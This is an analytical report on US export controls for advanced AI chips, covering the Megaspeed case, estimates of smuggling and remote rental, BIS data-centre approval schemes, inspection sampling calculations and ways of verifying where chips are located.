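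Large Chinese companies have not always hidden their identity to get access to advanced chips. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. She complained that the Commerce Department had left this route open.

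### Megaspeed

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. Investigators have looked into whether it smuggled chips and whether it has a hidden owner. It began as an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it passed to Huang Le Limited in March 2023 and to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, that November. The Associated Press reported from Singapore's corporate records that Megaspeed's assets grew about ninety-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion. Revenue rose from nothing to $294 million.

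On paper, Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in Singapore, so the headquarters test did not apply to its purchases. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had checked this and found no Chinese shareholders. But much of Megaspeed's money came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* describes a 2024 loan from Apex, an Alibaba company in Singapore, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security.

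Internal records that Reuters reviewed show that the two companies' dealings were closely matched. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries. In March 2025 Apex agreed to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 more systems, or roughly $3.4 million each. In July Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each, from Aivres, a Californian supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. Alibaba's deposits therefore roughly equalled the full price of the hardware.

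The 249 modules also match another entry, a $1.1 billion supplement to the Alibaba agreements that promised 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity by 28 February 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, the speed of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 2.5 petaflops each on 16-bit numbers. If each module is one such rack, the order would have contained 17,928 chips. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order, the import and the supplement therefore probably concern the same racks. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licences.

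If Alibaba did rent those racks, they gave it about 968 million TPP, some eighty times the limit that BIS introduced a year later. Renting on that scale was not clearly illegal at the time. Grunewald calls Megaspeed's rental business generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. He adds that the loan makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

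The evidence for smuggling is weaker. US officials who visited Speedmatrix's data centre in September 2024 found some chips still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese report on a New York Times investigation. The officials suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm proof, and new servers often stay in boxes until a building is ready for them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The US Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed.

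Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The police found too little evidence that Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, had committed this offence, although she received a warning for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. According to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips had gone to other countries without entering Singapore, and that Washington had not sent all the information his government had requested.

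Chips and computing power can reach parties a licence does not cover in two main ways. A buyer can resell or ship the chips to someone else, sometimes through shell companies or intermediaries in third countries that hide the final user. A data centre operator can also keep the chips and rent out access to them over the internet. Physical inspections can help detect the first, since they can show whether the chips are still where the operator reported them. They are less useful against the second, because the chips never move and a customer may rent through a subsidiary or reseller. Detecting it usually requires checks on customers' identity and ownership, along with records of who used the cluster.

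Grunewald writes that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that an audit by Nvidia found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 missing. Stanciuc instead describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the list Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold through hardware partners. The difference matters because chips left off a list may still be in a data centre in Johor, while chips an inspection failed to find may not be in Malaysia.

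Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. So the missing 50,000 chips are a reason to investigate, but nobody has shown they went to China. Bloomberg also has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the Blackwell rack to Shanghai, although the company that pledged the rack says it is a Megaspeed service provider.

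Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it announced that a US law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. A census would be most useful if it listed serial numbers, which investigators could compare with manufacturers' sales records and customs entries. A total alone would not reveal whether recently bought chips had replaced others that had left. Neither kind of census would show what Alibaba did with the capacity it rented.

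### The dispute over blacklisting Megaspeed

BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, more than two years after the Commerce Department began investigating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that he said four agencies had wanted the listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen". Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. President Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

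The Commerce Department has not explained the delay. One possible reason is that it had stopped adding anyone to its blacklist. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the department had added no names since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that the government was holding off on blacklisting more than 100 companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

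Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, noticed that BIS had left "footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, off Megaspeed's listing. He argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's supply, since most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. A BIS spokesman rejected this in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, saying that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, because a separate rule already covers foreign-made AI chips worldwide. The footnote may matter more for less powerful parts.

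The listing governs new exports and transfers, so it does not stop the chips already in Malaysia from running. The Malaysian government plans to go further by telling data centres there not to host or serve the seven companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. But Megaspeed rents space in other companies' buildings, so evicting it would mean moving tens of thousands of chips while their number is still disputed.

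### Estimates of smuggling and renting

In July 2025, US officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle 100,000.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a much higher estimate in the same year. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling comes to light only when someone is caught or talks. Grunewald co-wrote the estimate, so his later figures are not an independent check on it.

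The Financial Times instead examined sales, and concluded from dozens of contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. It described units the size of a large suitcase selling for about $489,000 each. If each unit was a server with eight B200s, $1 billion spent entirely on them would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At that pace, roughly 65,000 chips would be sold in a year, well inside the think tank's range. The B200, the most common model on this market, has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so fewer smuggled B200s can provide more computing power than a larger number of H100s.

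The largest figure for a single network comes from the news site The Information, which cited two people who know Alice Huang as saying she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald repeats this and notes that nobody knows how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. The claim has not been tested in court.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China would be renting about 24 per cent of its computing power abroad by the end of the year. In November, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half". If both estimates used the same total, smuggled chips would account for a little over a fifth.

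Neither share can be more reliable than the total used to calculate it, which includes China's own chips and an unknown number of smuggled ones. Suppose China is estimated to have 100 units of computing power, 24 of them rented abroad and 22 smuggled. If the smuggled amount were really twice as large, the total would be 122 and the rented share would fall from 24 per cent to just under 20 per cent, even though the amount rented had not changed.

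These estimates suggest that renting matters about as much as smuggling, so the November rule could be important. They also suggest that much of the computing power in question is in data centres that BIS could, in principle, ask to see.

### How an exemption can hide diverted chips

Operators relying on the May exemption do not have to register their chips, so a dishonest one can pass off newly arrived chips as existing stock. It can also ship its old chips to China and put newer ones in the empty racks, so the chip count stays the same. The exemption also allows "disposal", so the operator can record, say, 200 B200s as scrapped and sell them to a broker.

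Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said in the ChinaTalk discussion in January 2025 that checking data centres without a baseline of where the chips are was like looking for a needle in a haystack. There was no exemption at that time.

Some of the chips could be sorted by date, because the law and BIS's statements about it changed on known days. For an operator in Malaysia with a parent in Shenzhen, the dates divide them as follows.

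| When the chips arrived | Did the sale need a licence? | What the operator can say if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | No | It did not need one |
| 17 November 2023 to 12 May 2025 | Yes, if the seller knew about the parent | Very little, since the rule was in force |
| 13 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Yes, by BIS's account | BIS seemed to have dropped the requirement |
| From 31 May 2026 | Yes | Nothing, since BIS had just confirmed it |

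The operators in the third row have the best claim to leniency. BIS did not limit the exemption to them, so an operator that ignored a clear rule in 2024 may benefit as much as one that was misled in 2025. Owners of chips in the last row have a reason to claim that the chips arrived earlier.

The date of an order is a poor guide for this purpose. Speedmatrix ordered its GB300s in July 2025 and they seem to have arrived in November, but under a contract that runs for several years the gap could be much longer. If BIS accepted order dates, an operator could sign a large contract before a deadline and take delivery long after it. The date of the first sale can also be misleading. A dealer in Bangkok might buy a server in February 2025, keep it in a warehouse and sell it to the Shenzhen-owned operator in July 2026, while the maker's records would show only the lawful first sale.

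BIS would need the date each server reached the operator, preferably from records the operator did not write. Customs entries and the manufacturer's shipping list would be a good start, and a bank that lent money against the servers may have its own list. Serial numbers connect these records. In Shanghai, a single serial number was enough to identify the maker and model of a rack, while 32 H200 servers whose owner had not listed serial numbers were much harder to trace. If a server left the factory in early 2025 and reached the operator eighteen months later, BIS could ask who had it in between. It could also ask for serial numbers on disposal records and check whether a server recorded as scrapped later turned up somewhere else.

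Purchase dates are much less useful for checking who rents the chips. All 4,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur could have valid invoices from 2024, and the operator could still be renting them to a reseller that works for a company in Shenzhen.

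## What approved data centres had to promise and report

Operators that rely on the May 2026 exemption gave BIS no information about their chips or tenants in return. By contrast, in October 2024 BIS began offering data centres standing permission to receive restricted chips, but only if they first disclosed their customers and agreed to inspections and regular reports. Operators made these promises before the chips arrived, so BIS could still refuse anyone it did not trust.

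### The October 2024 scheme

BIS extended a programme that had previously covered companies in India and China. A data centre could apply if it was in a country for which the chips needed a licence, unless that country was under a US arms embargo, so an operator in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could apply. The Malaysian company with 4,000 H100s did not need the programme, because its suppliers needed no licence in 2024.

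BIS reviewed applications with officials from several departments, including Defense, Energy and State. Unless a law prevented it, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers. It also had to disclose any business with organisations on US blacklists, describe who could enter the building or log in to the machines, and explain how it identified cloud tenants. Its technology control plan had to state how much computing power each kind of use would need, which would have given BIS a figure to compare with later reports.

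BIS would also consider whether the applicant's government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology, and it told interested companies that their governments would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments. BIS described these assurances only in general terms. They could still have been valuable, since the host government is usually the only authority that can enter a data centre without the operator's consent. But a careful operator could fail to win approval because its government was unwilling to negotiate.

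BIS would set out an approved operator's conditions in a letter. It gave the example of a ban on providing computing power above certain thresholds to companies or countries of concern, and two years later it wrote a general limit into the regulations. An approved operator could move chips within its own country only to another of its approved sites.

Twice a year, the operator would report which chips it had received under the scheme, when they arrived and who took delivery. It would also describe how it was using its computing power and list its current customers. US officials could inspect the underlying records on site. Such reports from Megaspeed would have given officials an inventory to compare with its racks in 2024, although the inventory might have omitted chips that arrived outside the scheme.

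### Universal and national approvals

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the scheme in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or a short list of close allies could seek universal approval, which allowed them to build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. National approval covered one country and, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), was open to companies from almost anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The Malaysian company could have sought national approval, provided that its government reached an arrangement with the United States.

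Approved operators also did not have to compete with other buyers in the same country for a share of its quota. The Diffusion Rule gave many countries a quota of computing power, and licences for ordinary buyers counted against it. BIS explained that chips for approved operators would not count. It also said that the owner of the chips should apply for approval, which matters because the building often belongs to someone else.

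The conditions were much more detailed than in 2024. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required an accredited outside assessor to certify each year that an operator's data centres met a demanding US government security standard. It banned windows in server rooms and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to scrap old chips in a way that others could verify.

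Each February and August, an operator had to account for its chips and explain any that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Read literally, the rule required the number of chips installed at each site in the United States and the allied countries, but only a figure for computing power at sites elsewhere. This was probably a drafting error, since the risk of diversion was greater elsewhere.

Operators also had to report debts to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, and any shares those companies held in the operators. BIS would have wanted to know about ties like Alibaba's 2024 loan to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. But the lender, Apex, was a Singapore company, and the clause did not mention lenders' parent companies. BIS might still have caught the loan through a separate review of foreign influence over the operator.

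The conditions on remote use were looser than the rules in force now. An approved operator could not rent chips to companies headquartered outside the United States and its close allies for training the most powerful unpublished models. It could rent chips to the same companies for running existing models, but not to Chinese military or intelligence bodies. BIS wrote that it would restrict such rentals only if it also restricted them inside the United States. It dropped that principle in November 2026 by applying the 12 million TPP limit abroad to running models as well as training them.

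### Reaching a placement limit

A company with universal approval had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These shares were measured in TPP and included chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries.

For a US cloud company with a million H100s, the limits would have been:

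| Where the chips are | Largest share | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and the allied countries | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group, such as Malaysia | 7% | 70,000 |

Suppose the company already has 70,000 H100s in Malaysia, 7% of its total, and wants to add 10,000 more there. To keep Malaysia's share at 7%, it needs about 1,143,000 chips in total. It must therefore also install roughly 133,000 chips outside Malaysia, about thirteen for each one it adds there.

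An upgrade could also break the limit. If the company replaced its 70,000 Malaysian H100s with the same number of B300s and changed nothing elsewhere, Malaysia's share would rise from 7% to about 20%.

An inspector in Malaysia could not tell whether the company was within the limit without knowing how many chips it had everywhere else. A company could meet the limit on paper by overstating its chips in Virginia. But US officials could inspect the data centres there, and the manufacturers know roughly how many chips they have sold to each large customer.

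### The end of the scheme

BIS probably never approved a data centre. The regulations provided for a public list of approved companies, but A&O Shearman described the repeal without naming any operator that lost its approval. Operators also had little reason to apply from May 2025, because BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement and suppliers could ship to most countries without permission. When BIS wanted to approve companies in the UAE in July 2026, it created a separate list for them.

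BIS removed the scheme in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia. The company near Kuala Lumpur would now benefit from advance approval but can no longer apply for it. Its suppliers need licences instead.

The scheme could not have entirely replaced the May exemption. The Chinese-owned company with 500 B200s would almost certainly have failed the ownership review, so BIS still had to decide whether to tolerate such operators' use of the chips or try to stop it.

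### Licences for five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers an unacceptable diversion risk. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A&O Shearman describes how BIS will review applications for several groups of countries, but gives no presumption of approval or denial for these five.

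Exporters do not need a licence to ship to recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have a US ultimate parent, provided they file monthly reports. If a supplier sends 1,000 B200s to a US cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, it only has to report the shipment, while the same order from a Malaysian-owned competitor requires a licence. BIS probably trusts the US company more because US authorities can investigate and penalise its parent. However, having a US parent does not prevent theft or stop a tenant from secretly working for someone else.

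According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the monthly reports. An exporter knows what it delivered, but may know nothing about where a server later goes or who uses it. The reports should therefore give BIS a good record of arrivals, sooner than the old scheme's half-yearly reports would have. They are a weaker substitute for the old scheme's customer lists, because they come from the seller, not the company that deals with the tenants.

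### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms describe the November licence requirement for the UAE differently. Holland & Knight says it is new and exempts companies that BIS has already approved. A&O Shearman says it applies only to the extent that BIS's July 2026 rule already required a licence.

The July rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), supports A&O Shearman's account. BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries, but said it would "continue enforcing" the licence requirement for AI chips except where it had approved the recipient. For the most powerful chips, that requirement was part of the worldwide rule that BIS repealed in November. Without a replacement, the UAE's new status would have freed it from the requirement, so BIS had to name the country in the regulations. The wording was new, but suppliers had already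 needed licences for most buyers there.

Some press reports made the opposite mistake and described AI chips as licence-free for the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the July rule did not remove the licensing requirements. BIS approved three kinds of recipient:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
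- Eight US companies and their subsidiaries. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among them.
- The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or to apply again.

The July rule gives advance approval with far fewer published promises than in 2024. It does not require these recipients to list their customers, report their inventories or accept site visits in return for licence-free chips. The two governments may have agreed on such checks elsewhere, and BIS has an export control officer in the country. A new applicant can expect a decision within 30 days, based on its compliance record and US security interests.

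Approved data centres are still subject to the controls on end users and end uses. If G42 rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it would need a licence, just as an operator in Frankfurt would.

### H200 sales to China

In January 2026, BIS asked for more specific promises when it opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The route covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, so it excludes the B200. The US exporter has to certify the facts, many of which it has to get from its Chinese customer.

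According to BIS, the application must describe the buyer's physical security and how it checks its customers. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Russia or six other places, or have a parent company there. For a data centre in Shanghai, that could mean listing almost every customer. The buyer must not give remote access to military users or to organisations on the Entity List.

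Two further conditions cover the AI models that customers train on the chips. Neither the buyer nor a customer renting from it may pass a model's weights to anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees. They also may not let a barred party use the trained model remotely. These conditions are aimed at customers that train models for someone else. But a cloud provider does not normally see its tenants' files, so it may be promising something it cannot check itself.

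The independent testing requirement is much easier to enforce, because the laboratory tests a sample of every shipment before it leaves the United States. BIS can also check the 50% cap by comparing the exporter's shipments to China with its US sales. Neither check shows who uses the chips after they arrive.

In January BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Shenzhen company had a better chance of receiving H200s in China than at a subsidiary in Malaysia. A&O Shearman's summary of the November rule suggests that such subsidiaries may now qualify for case-by-case review too.

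### Which promises an outsider could check

The schemes relied on many of the same promises. Some of these promises leave records with a supplier, an auditor or a government, and others only with the operator.

| Promise | Evidence from someone else | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| It has the chips it reports | Manufacturers' sales records, customs entries | Which chips it has since scrapped or moved |
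| Its buildings are secure | An assessor's annual certificate | What happens between visits |
| It has no restricted-country owner | Company registers, some loan filings | Private agreements |
| It serves only the customers on its list | Registers, for the customers it names | Whether the list is complete |
| Its customers do only permitted work | Very little | Almost everything |
| Nobody passes on model weights | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

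The promises about hardware and buildings are the easiest to check, because an inspector can visit the site and compare what is there with records the operator did not write. Ownership is harder to check, as the dispute over Megaspeed's funding shows.

Customer lists are limited evidence of who uses a data centre, because an official can look up every company on the list and still miss a tenant that the operator left out, or one that rents through a reseller without the operator's knowledge.

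A promise that nobody can check in advance can still be useful, because making a false statement to BIS is itself a violation of the EAR. If an operator certified a customer list that left out a large Chinese tenant and an employee later revealed the omission, BIS could use the signed certification against the company.

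## Checking how many chips a data centre has and where they are

An inspector who finds every declared chip in its rack still has to check whether the building holds chips that the operator left off its list. Both checks require a list, and BIS doesn't have one for most sites.

### The baseline inventory

BIS's licence files and export filings record what suppliers sent and to whom. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that these records show total past deliveries, not what a site holds today. The abolished scheme for approved data centres required inventory logs, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not.

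Any exemption for existing chips needs a dated baseline list of the chips each operator had when the exemption began, with each chip's serial number, model, rack, supplier and date of arrival at the site.

The list goes out of date as chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, and an operator that reported 400 replacements would need to explain why. But the rate is based on roughly five replacements a year at one centre, so a higher figure is a reason to ask questions, but the rate is not a reliable limit. For each replacement, the operator should record the serial numbers of the old and new chips and where the broken one went, ideally with confirmation from the manufacturer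 or recycler that received it.

Chips can also go missing when a whole installation moves. In April, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is enough electricity for about 48,000 H100s. An inspector could compare serial numbers from before and after such a move to tell whether the same chips had arrived at the new site.

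### How many chips to check

Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips but has secretly sold 400 of them, or 2%. An inspector picks chips at random from the list and asks to see each one. Every pick has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that all *n* chips are present is about 0.98ⁿ. The inspector wants that chance to be 5% or less:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

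About 150 chips are therefore enough. The exact figure is 148, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice.

| Chips missing from 20,000 | Share missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 400 | 2% | 148 |
| 200 | 1% | 296 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2,781 |

The number of chips an inspector must check hardly depends on the size of the site. If 2% of the 4,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur were missing, an inspector would still have to check 146 to have a 95% chance of noticing. Small losses are very hard to find, but regulators care less about them. If the chips were B200s, 334 of them would reach the 12 million TPP limit, and checking about 180 would give a 95% chance of detecting the loss of that many.

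The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses each chip at random. But chips often leave in whole servers of eight, so an inspector who saves time by opening 19 servers and counting all 152 chips inside has only a 32% chance of finding any missing. A 95% chance would require checking about 145 separate servers.

It also assumes that the inspector can recognise a real chip. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to Super Micro used non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. If inspectors detected only half of such replicas, they would have to check about 300 chips instead of 148. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching equipment on and verifying the chip's identity with the cryptographic key stored inside it.

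Under another of their proposals, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or trade office. They expect this to add little to a data centre's ordinary repairs. That is true for a handful of chips, but 148 is more than the 20,000-chip site would normally replace in a year and a half. Meeting the deadline is also weak evidence of where the chips were kept, since a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a day if it got through customs.

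### Chips that nobody declared

An inspector who samples from the operator's list can never pick a chip that isn't on it. If the operator declares 20,000 chips and keeps another 3,000 in the next hall, the inspector could check all 20,000 and find nothing wrong.

To find unlisted chips, the inspector has to choose racks at random from the floor plan, read the serial numbers there and look them up in the list. If 3,000 of 23,000 chips were unlisted, a random check of 22 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, this works only if the inspector can enter every room. The sample would not include chips in a hall missing from the floor plan or in a warehouse across the road.

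### How many checks BIS can make

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. In 1,786 of them, officials checked goods after delivery. BIS export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,600. According to the findings of a 2025 House bill on congress.wiki, these officers made over 1,400 checks the year before.

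BIS's post-delivery checks cover every kind of controlled product, not only AI chips. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects, some still under construction. Visiting each one twice a year would take 234 checks, about 13% of all the post-delivery checks BIS made worldwide. Counting chips properly also takes time. At five minutes a chip, one inspector would need more than twelve hours to count 148 chips.

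BIS's whole enforcement arm had 247 positions in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). BIS's annual report does not give the number of export control officers. BIS asked Congress for 18 more of these officers for 2026. Its request for 2027 includes 40 more and a total budget of $450 million, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

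Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. They also consider remote video inspections, in which an auditor directs staff around the building in real time. These cost less but are easier to fake, because an operator could replace the camera feed with a synthetic one.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

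A chip that is connected to the internet can give evidence of its location without a visit. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = (reply time − time the chip needs to sign) × signal speed ÷ 2

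Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each kilometre of fibre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres of fibre.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A reply over fibre takes at least 3 milliseconds. Cable detours and router delays might raise that to 8 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 800 kilometres. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, but even if the signal had travelled partly by radio, the chip would be within 1,200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

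A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. A regulator can use this method to confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but needs other evidence to show that it is in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that timing a chip's replies to a landmark server can locate the chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method of calculation. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but the signal may not reach a chip indoors, and someone can fake it with equipment costing about $200. For a chip in Malaysia, a rough location is usually enough to rule out China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark server in the city would have to receive a chip's reply within about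 2 milliseconds to rule out China.

Several landmarks give a better estimate than one, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. But a landmark's recorded location can be wrong. In the test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 measuring points appeared to get a reply from far away in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible. Its registered address was wrong, and the method discarded it as an outlier.

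### Relays, stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler could leave a small computer in Malaysia that forwards each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen. The chip would sign it correctly, but the extra 2,500 kilometres each way would add at least 25 milliseconds. The relay works only if the verifier allows that much delay. The verifier has to allow some, because reply times vary even when the chip is in Malaysia.

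Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a system that would reduce this variation by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. On ordinary 5G, replies that weren't relayed took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds, and a relay from 750 kilometres away hardly changed the typical time. On a faster type of 5G connection, the spread fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres. The simulation used a cell with no other traffic. The design also needs new hardware, so it can't help with chips already installed.

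If the verifier estimates distance from typical internet speeds, a distant chip on fast private fibre will look closer than it is because it replies sooner than expected. Using the physical limit on signal speed avoids this error, but enlarges the circle within which each chip could be.

Stealing the key is a more serious attack because it removes the delay. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the landmark would measure its distance to the computer instead of the chip. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their behaviour. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

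Chips that are switched off or have no internet connection do not reply to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, when much diversion happens. An installed chip might not reply because it has failed, or because it is running in China on a closed network. Location checks would still save inspectors work. If 19,700 of 20,000 chips replied from the right area, an inspector could ask to see just the other 300.

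### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 and described it as an optional tool that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their chips running well. It said its chips contained no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, has become part of Nvidia's response to chip smuggling.

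A program on each server sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, which can show the operator's inventory by location. Nvidia also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. According to Nvidia, these checks work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service could therefore list the 4,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur but could not confirm that they are genuine.

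In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, Tom's Hardware reported. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

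Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The software's main weakness is that it runs on the operator's own servers. Rajaraman and colleagues object that an operator can disable or remove such a program. The software also cannot find undeclared chips on servers that do not run it. It should therefore be most useful with operators who want to show they are complying.

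### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips use a mechanism that can reveal diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and Commerce could instead accept inspections, inventories or company attestations.

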